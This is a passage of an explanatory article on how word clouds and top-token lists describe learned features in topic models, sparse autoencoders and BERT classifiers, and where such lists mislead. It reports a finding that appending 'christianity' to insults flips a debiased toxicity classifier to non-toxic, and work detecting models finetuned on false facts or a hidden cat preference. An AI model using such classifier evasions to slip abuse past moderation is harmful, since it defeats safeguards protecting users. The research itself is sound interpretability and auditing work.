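# Word clouds and top-token lists as explanations of learned features: what they show and where they mislead

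## How word clouds and top-token lists are made

A language model or topic model stores what it has learned as unlabeled numbers. To find out what the model has learned, researchers look for parts of it that each respond to some pattern in the data, then try to describe that pattern in words. Such a part, whether a single unit or a direction inside the trained model, is called a learned feature. Researchers usually start explaining a feature by printing the words most strongly tied to it. A top-token list sorts these words by score, while a word cloud shows the same kind of scores through font size, with the highest-scoring words largest.

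Word clouds and top-token lists need explaining because the tokens "most strongly tied" to a feature can be chosen by several quite different calculations, and a reader who sees only the finished display usually can't tell which one produced it.

### What there is to label

Topic models came first. A topic model infers a set of topics from a collection of documents, without anyone naming the themes in advance. Each topic is a probability distribution that assigns some probability to every word in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The software labels the topics only with numbers, such as "topic 17", so a person has to decide whether topic 17 concerns banking, rivers, or a writing habit such as one contributor's frequent use of "however". A vocabulary may contain fifty thousand words, which is too many for that person to read every probability.

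A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model produces a vector for each token, a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that point. The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, which is one coordinate of such a vector. A feature's activation measures how strongly it responds at a given token.

Neurons proved hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition. A model with more patterns to track than neurons may represent each pattern with its own combination of neurons, so any single neuron takes part in many patterns. If that is right, it makes more sense to label directions in the space the neurons span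 than to label individual neurons, which will often have no simple description.

The usual tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the sum as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of neuron activations at one place in the text, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The activations come out of the first half of the network, the encoder:

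$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The second half, the decoder, holds the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds them up again. Training balances two costs, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out for the basic version of the network. In the notation used here,

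$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert f(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The first term charges the network for getting the state wrong. The second charges it for every bit of activation, so it can afford only a few active features at a time. A larger $\alpha$ buys sparser activations and a worse reconstruction.

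Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They did most of their detailed analysis on a dictionary with 4,096 features.

An SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the reconstructed state when it does. A word list can be made from either vector, and the choice affects which words appear.

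Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, define a feature's vector in a way that covers both neurons and SAE directions. They use an invertible map $\mathcal{F}$ from the model's internal state to a list of feature activations. Setting one feature's activation to 1 and all the others to 0, then applying the inverse map, gives that feature's vector $\mathbf{v}_f$. For an SAE, the inverse is only approximate because the reconstruction is imperfect. The vector $\mathbf{v}_f$ is one axis of the space for a neuron and the decoder direction for an SAE feature.

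Labels matter more as dictionaries grow. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with about 65,000 features at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. That is about 1.7 million features, too many to look through one by one. Their tool compares a concept word, such as "panda", with a description of each feature written by another language model, and by default shows the features whose similarity exceeds 0.5. A feature with a bad description is missing from the results or appears under the wrong word.

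### From tag clouds to feature pages

Word clouds became popular as a way to navigate websites. The photo-sharing site Flickr introduced one in 2004 that showed users' photo tags sized by popularity, and Del.icio.us and Technorati had theirs at around the same time. Tag clouds quickly fell out of fashion, and Flickr's entire acceptance speech for a Webby Award in 2006 was "sorry about the tag clouds". People continued to use word clouds to summarise text, with words sized by frequency instead of tag counts.

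Topic modellers usually printed the ten or twenty most probable words of each topic in a row or column and left readers to infer the theme.

*Visualizing Stacked Autoencoder Language Learning* (Barron and Whitehead, 2016) used word clouds to visualize the hidden units of a neural network. Barron and Whitehead trained stacked autoencoders on Wikipedia articles, each represented as a bag of words, a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary and no record of word order. For each hidden unit, they looked for the input vector, of limited overall size, that would activate the unit most strongly. Each entry in that vector is a score for one word and sets that word's font size in the cloud.

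For a unit in the first layer the search has a known answer, at least where the limit is on the vector's length. If $\mathbf{u}$ holds the unit's incoming weights and $c$ is the greatest length allowed, the best input is

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = c\,\frac{\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

so the cloud is simply a picture of the unit's weights. Units higher up need an actual search, and Barron and Whitehead point to gradient ascent, which changes the input again and again in whatever direction raises the activation.

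Barron and Whitehead's first test was an easy one, with 41 hand-picked words from four categories: weekdays, months, basketball teams and football teams. The first layer had four units and the second had two. Each first-layer unit ended up with a cloud for one category, and the second layer grouped the two sports in one unit and the two kinds of time word in the other. The second test used the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia, after the removal of stop words such as "the" and "of", with 200 units in the first layer and 50 in the second. These clouds were less coherent, and one unit mixed compass directions with "united states", "british" and "world". Barron and Whitehead also give a warning that applies to word clouds generally, which is that font sizes are comparable only within one cloud. A large word in one unit's cloud may have a smaller score than a small word in another's.

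SAE features are mostly presented on web pages, one for each feature. Bricken and colleagues published displays for all the features of 90 dictionaries, showing activating examples (passages of text in which the feature is active) and the feature's effects on the model's output. The best-known public collection is Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features from many models. Shu and colleagues reproduce one of its pages. Two columns, headed "Positive Logits" and "Negative Logits", list the tokens with the highest and lowest logits for the feature. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The page also has two histograms. The upper one shows how many of a random sample of the feature's non-zero activations fall at each strength, and the lower one shows how many tokens fall at each logit score. The rest of the page is example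 text, with the tokens that strongly activate the feature highlighted.

The highlighted tokens on such a page come from text that went into the model, while the two columns come from a calculation of what the feature would push the model to write. These methods have almost nothing in common, but readers can easily mistake their results for a single piece of evidence about one thing.

### Topic words

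For a topic $z$, the standard list ranks each word $w$ by $p(w\mid z)$, its probability under the topic. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the most widely used topic model, a common way of fitting assigns every word occurrence in the collection to one topic and then counts:

$$p(w\mid z) = \frac{n_{wz}+\beta}{n_z+V\beta}$$

$n_{wz}$ is the number of occurrences of word $w$ assigned to topic $z$, $n_z$ is the total number of occurrences assigned to $z$, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\beta$ is a small constant that keeps unseen words from getting zero probability. If the fit assigns 10,000 occurrences to a topic and 300 of them are "bank", then "bank" scores close to 0.03. The list contains the ten highest-scoring words.

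Ranking words by how often they occur in a topic favours common words, because a word that is frequent everywhere will usually be frequent in any one topic too. Topic modellers therefore remove stop words first, and some also rerank words by exclusivity, the degree to which a word belongs to one topic rather than many.

### Ranking tokens by what a feature fires on

A topic in a topic model already has one score per word, but a feature in a language model has an activation at every token in every text. There may be billions of these activations, so someone has to summarize them as one score per word.

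The most common method doesn't rank tokens at all. It ranks passages. Shu and colleagues call it MaxAct. Each passage $x$ in a large corpus gets a score, the dot product of the model's internal state for that passage, $\mathbf{h}(x)$, with the feature's vector $\mathbf{v}_f$:

$$s(x)=\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{v}_f$$

The state comes from the layer that the SAE reads. Researchers sort the passages by score and use the first few as the feature's examples, though they often mix in some weaker ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a version that favors the highest activations but also draws on other parts of the range. A pruned version removes incidental nearby text by deleting tokens from each passage as long as the remaining text keeps at least half of the original activation. According to Shu and colleagues, pruning finds more of the relevant examples but also lets in more irrelevant ones.

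To get from passages to a list of tokens, collect every place $j$ in the corpus where the token $t_j$ is $w$, and combine the activations $a_j$ at those places. With $n_w$ for the number of such places, the three obvious ways are

$$s_{\max}(w)=\max_{j:\,t_j=w} a_j,\qquad s_{\mathrm{mean}}(w)=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{j:\,t_j=w} a_j,\qquad s_{\mathrm{total}}(w)=\sum_{j:\,t_j=w} a_j$$

These sound like minor variants of one another. In an invented example, a feature responds to lending and fires on four tokens in a corpus. "Usury" occurs only twice, with activations of 9 and 8.

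| Token | Occurrences | Fires on | Mean when firing | Maximum | Mean over all occurrences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usury | 2 | 2 | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 17 |
| loan | 200 | 180 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 900 |
| bank | 1,000 | 400 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| the | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 2,000 |

For the same feature and corpus, ranking tokens by maximum activation gives the order "usury", "bank", "loan", "the". Ranking by mean activation over all occurrences gives "usury", "loan", "bank", "the". Ranking by total activation reverses the mean order, giving "the", "bank", "loan", "usury".

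All three rules are valid, but each can mislead. The maximum identifies the token with the highest single activation, so one unusual occurrence can put a token at the top. The mean is the expected activation at a random occurrence of the token, but ranking by it treats an average over two occurrences of "usury" as being as reliable as an average over a thousand of "bank". The total shows how the feature's activation is distributed across tokens, and in this corpus 44% of it falls on "the". Because the total equals the mean multiplied by $n_w$, a token with weak activations can rank first if it is frequent enough.

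The mean can be taken over all of a token's occurrences or only those where the feature fires. The token "the" scores 0.04 by the first method and 2 by the second. Both methods give the same ranking here, but the second would make "the" look half as good as "bank", even though "the" is a very poor clue that the feature is active.

Researchers can also filter the list. Requiring at least ten occurrences removes "usury", and excluding stop words removes "the". The order of the remaining two words, "bank" and "loan", still depends on the ranking rule. "Bank" comes first by maximum or total activation, while "loan" comes first by mean activation.

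Making a word cloud out of the scores brings in one more choice. Suppose the largest font is 40 points. A linear scale gives a word with score $t$ a size of about

$$40\times\frac{t-t_{\min}}{t_{\max}-t_{\min}}$$

with a floor of 1 point for the lowest. With the totals above, "the" gets 40 points, "bank" 32, "loan" 18 and "usury" 1. Many programs take logarithms first, because word counts tend to span several orders of magnitude. Then "bank" grows to 38 points and "loan" to 33, and a reader would take the three big words for near equals.

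Every input-based list also depends on the corpus used to make it, so a feature that never fires in that corpus gets no list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such "dead" features made up as much as 29% of some dictionaries for Gemma 2.

### Word clouds from a local surrogate

A model that classifies whole sentences typically reduces each sentence to a single vector, so a feature has one activation for the whole sentence and no per-token activations to add up. Each word's contribution must be estimated in some other way. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) faced this problem in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, with classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model often adapted to such tasks. Some of their classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, and others detected toxic comments.

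They used LIME, a technique that explains a complicated model's behaviour around one input by fitting a simple model there, the local surrogate. LIME normally explains a classifier's final output. Wong and colleagues pointed it at the activation of a feature instead. For sentences it works roughly like this:

1. Take a sentence and make many copies, each with some of the words deleted at random.
2. Run every copy through the model and record the feature's activation.
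3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from which words are present, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original.

In symbols, if $a_k$ is the activation for copy $k$, $z_{kj}$ is 1 when that copy keeps word $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $\pi_k$ is the weight for closeness, the regression for one sentence finds

$$\arg\min_{\beta}\;\sum_k \pi_k\Big(a_k-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{kj}\Big)^2$$

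A large positive $\beta_j$ means that word $j$ raises the activation in this sentence, and a negative one means that the word lowers it.

That gives scores for one sentence, and a feature needs scores across all of them. The main text of the paper describes fitting surrogates around the examples that activate a feature most, and for images that is what Wong and colleagues did: they took the top image and ran LIME on it. For text, the procedure in their appendix is different. They ran LIME on every sentence of the validation set, the part of the data kept out of training, and averaged each word's weight over all its occurrences there:

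$$\hat{\beta}_w=\frac{1}{K_w}\sum_{ij:\,w_{ij}=w}\beta_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is word $j$ of sentence $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is its weight, and $K_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs. The 30 words with the highest averages went into an off-the-shelf word cloud generator.

The difference matters because surrogates around the top few sentences describe the feature where it activates most strongly, whereas an average over the validation set describes it across all sentences, including those where it barely activates. The average also has the same weakness as the mean in the lending example. The algorithm as printed sets no minimum count, so a word that occurs once, in a sentence where LIME happened to give it a large weight, is ranked on the same terms as a word that received large weights in many sentences.

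The earlier rules credit the token at which the activation appears, even if a word several places back caused it. LIME credits the words whose removal changes the activation. However, its surrogate assumes that each word contributes separately, which fails for phrases like "not good", where the effect of "good" depends on "not".

### Ranking tokens by what a feature writes

An output-based list contains the tokens that a feature makes the model more likely to write. The method that takes the least compute doesn't use any text.

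At the very end of a language model, two operations turn the internal state into a logit for every token. The first is a normalisation step, the layer norm, which puts the vector on a standard scale. The second is a multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row, an output vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabulary projection takes a feature's own vector and sends it through those last two steps as though it were the whole state. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write it as

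$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{w}$ is the score of one token. On this reading, the feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues keep the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens.

The residual stream is the justification for applying the final matrix to a feature from the middle of the model. Every layer of these models reads from one running vector and adds its result back to it, so directions found in the middle layers are in the same space as the output vectors. However, the projection leaves out the effect of the later layers on that running vector.

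A two-dimensional example makes the arithmetic plain. It leaves out the layer norm, as the formula of Shu and colleagues also does. (In two dimensions the normalisation would squash nearly every vector to either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and there would be nothing left to see.) Let the feature's vector be $\mathbf{v}=(1,2)$, and give three tokens the output vectors debt (1, 2), repay (0, 2) and loan (2, 0). The score of a token is the dot product of its output vector with $\mathbf{v}$:

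- debt: 1×1 + 2×2 = 5
- repay: 0×1 + 2×2 = 4
- loan: 2×1 + 0×2 = 2

So the list reads debt, repay, loan.

All three tokens on the list have positive scores, but the feature doesn't necessarily make all of them more likely. A language model turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so only the differences between logits matter. Suppose the whole vocabulary consisted of these three tokens, each starting with a probability of one third. Adding one unit of the feature would raise debt to about 71% but lower repay to 26% and loan to 3.5%. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, most of them far below the top of the ranking. The tokens at the very top will therefore normally become more likely, but tokens further down can have positive scores and still become less likely.

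The length of the output vectors matters too. A fourth token with the output vector (3, 3) would score 9 and take first place, even though the vector for "debt" points in exactly the feature's direction and the new token's vector doesn't. Shu and colleagues note that frequent words often have long vectors, which can spoil a list. They describe a correction that lowers the scores of tokens that score well for many features.

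Making a top-token list also requires choosing which vector to project and against which matrix. The vector can be an SAE feature's encoder vector or its decoder direction, and the matrix can be the language model's input matrix (the embedding) or its output matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations on SAE features from three models, and measured how well descriptions written from each list picked out text that activates the feature. The decoder direction with the output matrix had the best average in each model, so they used that. However, the samples were small, with 24 to 64 features per model, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A larger follow-up on the choice of matrix, with 120 to 320 features per model, also leaned toward the output matrix, but its intervals overlapped too. This combination is a sensible default, but these results don't establish that it is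 the best one.

The alternative to projecting a feature is to turn it up and see what happens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this TokenChange. They ran 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each through the model and recorded the logits at every position. Then they ran the prompts again with the feature clamped, meaning that they held its activation at a fixed value $m$ throughout, and recorded the logits a second time. The score of a token $u$ is its average change over all $N$ positions:

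$$\Delta(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,t}\Big[\ell^{\,f=m}_{p,t}(u)-\ell_{p,t}(u)\Big]$$

where $\ell_{p,t}(u)$ is the logit of $u$ at position $t$ of prompt $p$. With 32 prompts of 32 tokens, $N$ is 1,024. They kept the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

The main advantage over projection is that the change passes through every later layer before anyone measures it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call projection correlative and say that TokenChange intervenes causally in the model. But the prompts are random, and a clamped feature is active at every position. A feature that normally fires only in legal contracts is switched on in recipes and football reports, so the average may describe an effect that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

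Another method is to switch the feature off. *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, subtracts the feature's direction, multiplied by its activation, from the neuron activations. It then colours each token of a real passage by whether the model now predicts it better or worse. For one feature, the change appeared to affect only tokens related to LaTeX, the typesetting language. Predictions cannot change before the feature first fires, because its activation is zero until then, so removal tests the feature only in contexts where it operates. The result is a marked-up passage, and producing a top-token list requires averaging over many such passages.

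Many of these lists go to a second language model, which writes a description for human readers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this. Researchers also generate descriptions from activating examples in the same way. The phrase at the top of a feature page is often one of these descriptions, and it lacks whatever information the list left out.

### What drops out on the way

These methods all produce a set of tokens with at most one number for each. They discard word order, which some features depend on. For example, a feature that fires on the first word of each sentence would get an input-based list such as "The", "In", "It" and "He", and a reader could easily miss that the feature responds to position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their output-based methods, which can describe only what vocabulary tokens can express and may struggle with features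 that track position.

The list also omits context. The lending feature fires on 400 of 1,000 occurrences of "bank". The other 600 might be river banks, or they might be banks in stories about robberies. The feature would be different in each case, but "bank" would be on the list in both. The problem is worse for "the", because the feature fires on only 2% of its occurrences, and only the surrounding words distinguish those from the rest.

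A list of the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens also omits most of the ranking. GPT-2, one of the models in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the list leaves out 50,157 of them.

Many displays also omit the scores. The list "debt, repay, loan" looks the same whether the scores are 5, 4 and 2; 5, 4.9 and 4.8; or 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. In the second case the cut-off after three words is probably arbitrary, and in the third the feature may hardly affect the output. A word cloud roughly preserves the proportions between scores but loses their overall level, because the software scales every cloud to fill its box. The lower histogram on a Neuronpedia page restores some of this information by showing whether a few tokens score far above the rest or the top tokens score only slightly higher than many others.

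## The case for word lists as explanations

Researchers who work with features still use top-token lists, though they know the lists leave out context, word order and most of the ranking. Some regard a set of words as the natural form for an explanation. Shu and colleagues define explaining an SAE feature as choosing, from the whole vocabulary, a small set of words that represents what the feature means. By that definition, a good list is a complete explanation, and a sentence summarizing it is convenient but not necessary.

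### Cost and coverage

Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary takes one matrix multiplication, while finding its activating examples requires running the model over a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each method needs to cover every neuron in three sizes of Gemma 2. For the activating examples, they assumed a small corpus, 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, as Neuronpedia does.

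| Model | Activating examples | Vocabulary projection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 139 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 136 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 250 |

With a corpus closer to what a model trains on, they put the gap at seven to eight orders of magnitude.

The projection figure is easy to reproduce. Gemma 2 2B has internal vectors of 2,304 numbers, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and about 240,000 neurons, and each score takes 2,304 multiplications and about as many additions:

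$$2\times 2{,}304\times 256{,}000\times 240{,}000\approx 2.8\times 10^{14}$$

The figure for activating examples is probably about three times too high. It is based on six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb that normally covers training, whereas running a model takes about two. With the lower figure, projection would still take at least 45 times less computation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list TokenChange, which clamps a feature and records which tokens rise, as needing even less compute. That is hard to reconcile with the method, because each neuron needs its own clamped run over 1,024 tokens. Covering 240,000 neurons therefore takes about 245 million tokens, while collecting activating examples takes 3.2 million. On these numbers, TokenChange saves compute only in studies of fewer than about 3,000 features, so the compute argument for word lists applies mainly to projection.

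Projection also needs only the model's weights, so it gives a list for every feature, including features whose best examples are in private training data and features that never fire on the available corpus. Researchers have used such lists to find text that activates inactive features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, a 2026 paper on image models, objects to descriptions based on the most activating images partly because they rely on a fixed set of images.

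How well descriptions work without activating examples depends on the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions by whether sentences written to fit them activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. For one group of Gemma 2 SAE features, descriptions based on projection and TokenChange together came within 3.5 percentage points of those based on activating examples. For one group of GPT-2 features, they succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 40% for descriptions based on activating examples.

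### Seeing the scores directly

A reader of an automated description relies on a second language model to describe the feature, and often on a third to check the description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the common method of checking, in which a "simulator" model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature would activate at each token. Either model can make mistakes, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the quality of their descriptions depended on the wording of the prompt.

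Two people who run the same calculation on the same model and corpus get the same top-token list. They may disagree about what it means, but they can point to the specific tokens in dispute. If a list contains "loan", "debt" and "river", a reader can see that "river" doesn't fit. A model asked for a short description may well write "financial terms" and leave out "river", even though that word could have been the first sign that the feature was about something else.

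Tokens are also useful for finding features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students tried a tool that shows SAE features through snippets of text, and three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them.

Someone who suspects from a word list that a classifier reacts to a certain word can also test this by adding the word to a sentence or removing it, then checking whether the classifier's output changes.

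### Debugging with word clouds

Wong and colleagues did this in 2021 with BERT classifiers. The final layer of such a classifier multiplies each feature's activation $f_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_i w_i f_i$$

Normally nearly every feature has a non-zero weight, and BERT has 768 of them, far too many clouds to read. Wong and colleagues kept the features and replaced the final layer with a sparse one, using a method called the elastic net. In its simplest form, for $N$ examples with correct answers $y_n$, it minimises

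$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n}\big(b+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x_n)-y_n\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first part penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes the size of the weights. The last term, a sum of absolute values, pushes weak weights to exactly zero. Classification uses a version with a different error term. They fitted layers for many values of $\lambda$ and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. The resulting toxicity classifiers used fewer than ten features per class, and accuracy on toxic comments fell only from 83.3% to 82.5%.

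They first studied Toxic-BERT, a classifier of online comments that was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. Measuring that bias had required specially collected labels for the groups each comment mentioned. The bias was easy to see in the word clouds for the sparse layer, where words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for features that count towards toxicity. In the dense layer, only 7.5% of the words for the ten features with the largest weights referred to identity groups.

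Other researchers had trained a model, Debiased-BERT, to reduce this bias. Identity words no longer stood out in its toxicity clouds, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that lower the toxicity score. If the clouds were right, the training had reversed the bias instead of removing it, and a commenter could get an insult past the classifier by mentioning a religion.

Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly. This changed the label to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The standard version, which has a dense layer, classed 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic, but Wong and colleagues don't report how many it classed as non-toxic before the change.

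This is good evidence that the clouds had pointed to something real, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the paper's three printed examples, the toxicity score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and falls by 0.03 to 0.06, so a small change was enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. The paper also reports no control with a neutral word, and adding "furniture" to the end of an insult might flip some labels too.

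Next they used clouds to edit film reviews automatically. Each feature has one cloud of words that raise its activation and another of words that lower it. For each sentence, the program did the following:

1. Find the words that count as evidence for the predicted label. These are words in the raising cloud of a feature with a positive weight for that label, or in the lowering cloud of a feature with a negative weight.
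2. Pick one of these words, and its feature, at random.
3. Replace it with a random word from the same feature's opposite cloud.

Changing "likable" to "irritating" in "something likable about the marquis" lowered the positive sentiment score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps flipped the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. The comparison covers only sentences where both layers yielded a swap, but Wong and colleagues found similar results without that restriction.

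The gap between the layers is more informative than the 73.1% itself, since any decent sentiment classifier should give a lower score when "irritating" replaces "likable". Both layers use the same features, but many of the dense layer's features have clouds that mix praise with complaint, so swapping words between a feature's two clouds may not reverse the sentiment. The sparse layer's clouds were the better guide to what would change a prediction. Even for the sparse layer, the experiment can't show that the chosen feature caused the flip, because a new word also changes other features' activations.

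### Why it worked, and when it would have failed

Much of this success came from the sparse layer. It used so few features that a person could look at every word cloud that mattered. Each feature's effect was also known exactly, because its weight times its activation was added directly to the score. By contrast, a feature in the middle of a large language model affects the output through many later layers, so no single weight summarizes its effect.

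The remaining part was the test on altered sentences. (Wong and colleagues also studied whether people could predict a model's choices, but they used image visualizations, so their study is not evidence for word clouds.) Later work on text classifiers shows that this test is needed, because a plausible pattern may make no difference to the model being studied. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as relying on how many words the two sentences share. Of ten candidate patterns, six affected both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and three more affected only BERT.

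Wong and colleagues also found that the most important features of an ordinary dense layer can give a badly wrong picture of the classifier. They measured accuracy using only the five features with the largest weights, then using all the others. Chance accuracy is about 50%.

| Task | Layer | All features | Top five only | Top five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
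| Film-review sentiment | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | Dense | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| Toxic comments | Sparse | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Insults | Dense | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Insults | Sparse | 77.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

Removing the dense sentiment classifier's top five features barely affected its performance, so even accurate word clouds for those features would have described parts the classifier hardly depended on. One of the five had the second-largest weight for positive sentiment, but its cloud consisted of negative words.

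Large weights can be misleading because they can cancel. Suppose two features fire on praise with nearly equal activations, and the layer gives them weights of 3 and −2.9. Their clouds are accurate and look alike, and the large weights make both features look important. But when both activations rise by one unit, the score rises by only 3 − 2.9 = 0.1. The elastic net penalizes both weights, so it would tend to drop one feature and give the other a weight close to 0.1.

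The near-chance figures may exaggerate the problem, though. On a test set split evenly between two classes, a classifier that gives every comment the same label scores exactly 50%. Removing hundreds of terms from the sum shifts all the scores, and they can all land on one side of the threshold unless somebody resets it, even if the remaining features still separate the comments well. Sparsity also didn't always help. In three of the twelve toxicity classifiers in the full results, the top five features of the sparse layer scored 50.0%.

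A classifier with a new final layer is a different classifier, so the word clouds may not describe the original, which is the one its users want to understand. The "christianity" result seems to have carried over to the original, but it took a separate test to check this.

### Discoveries from token lists since 2025

The same kind of word that exposed the problem with Toxic-BERT also turned up in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and stand in for human approval during training. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. One small model's list begins with "LOVE" and "felicity",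 and has "blacks" near the bottom, alongside "killers" and "massacres".

A researcher who tested only a few suspicious words, rather than the full set, could easily have missed this. Christian and colleagues then searched for longer answers and again found low scores for references to identity groups, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. They also compared the models' rankings with an independent record of human preferences: votes from a website where people choose between pairs of concepts.

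This case suits a list because the list ranks tokens by the model's final score, so nobody has to guess how a hidden feature affects the output. But the rankings changed with the wording of the question, and frequent tokens tended to score too high.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made lists from hidden directions instead. They studied 33 models that researchers had given extra training on narrow material, such as false facts or risky financial advice. They wanted to work out what that training was about without seeing the data.

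They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{m=1}^{10{,}000}\Big[\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_m)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_j(x_m)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j(x_m)$ is the middle-layer state at position $j$ of text $x_m$. Vocabulary projection was one method used to turn each average difference into a token list. Patchscope produced better lists by inserting the difference vector into a prompt of repeated words and recording what the model predicts next.

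One of the 33 models was trained only on number sequences, chosen in a way that gave it a preference for cats. Its list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best position for each model, a grading model rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the extra training.

To test whether the lists led to correct conclusions, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5, along with text that the tuned models had written under steering with the same directions. GPT-5 could also send the models up to five prompts. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, according to a grader that knew the true answer. Without the lists and steered text, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, GPT-5's answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the lists and steered text, and for 1% without them.

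They also intervened on the directions in nine tuned models, made by training each of three original models separately on three sets of false facts. In each tuned model, they replaced the part of its state that lay along a direction with the matching part from the original model. On average, this made the tuned models' predictions on the false-fact training data worse, so the models had been using what the lists pointed to.

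GPT-5 received the lists and the steered text together, so it is unclear how much it could have worked out from the lists alone. The method also depends on the training being narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, GPT-5's average grade was 2 or lower in every setting they tried. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

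## The case against bare word lists

Word lists have worked best when a single word identifies the feature, as "cat" and "christianity" did, but many features have no such word. Some researchers object that a list leaves out the context that gives a feature its meaning, and they would show readers whole passages or a written description instead. Others distrust any readable summary, whether a list or a sentence, until someone has used it to predict what the feature does. They would keep testing the summary and rewrite it when it fails.

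### When the context carries the meaning

Bricken and colleagues found a feature, in a dictionary of only 512, that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. It also fires on words like "special" and "this" when a noun follows. An input-based list for this feature would begin with "the", and none of the words below it would indicate mathematics. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of context, so their input-based lists would all start with the same word.

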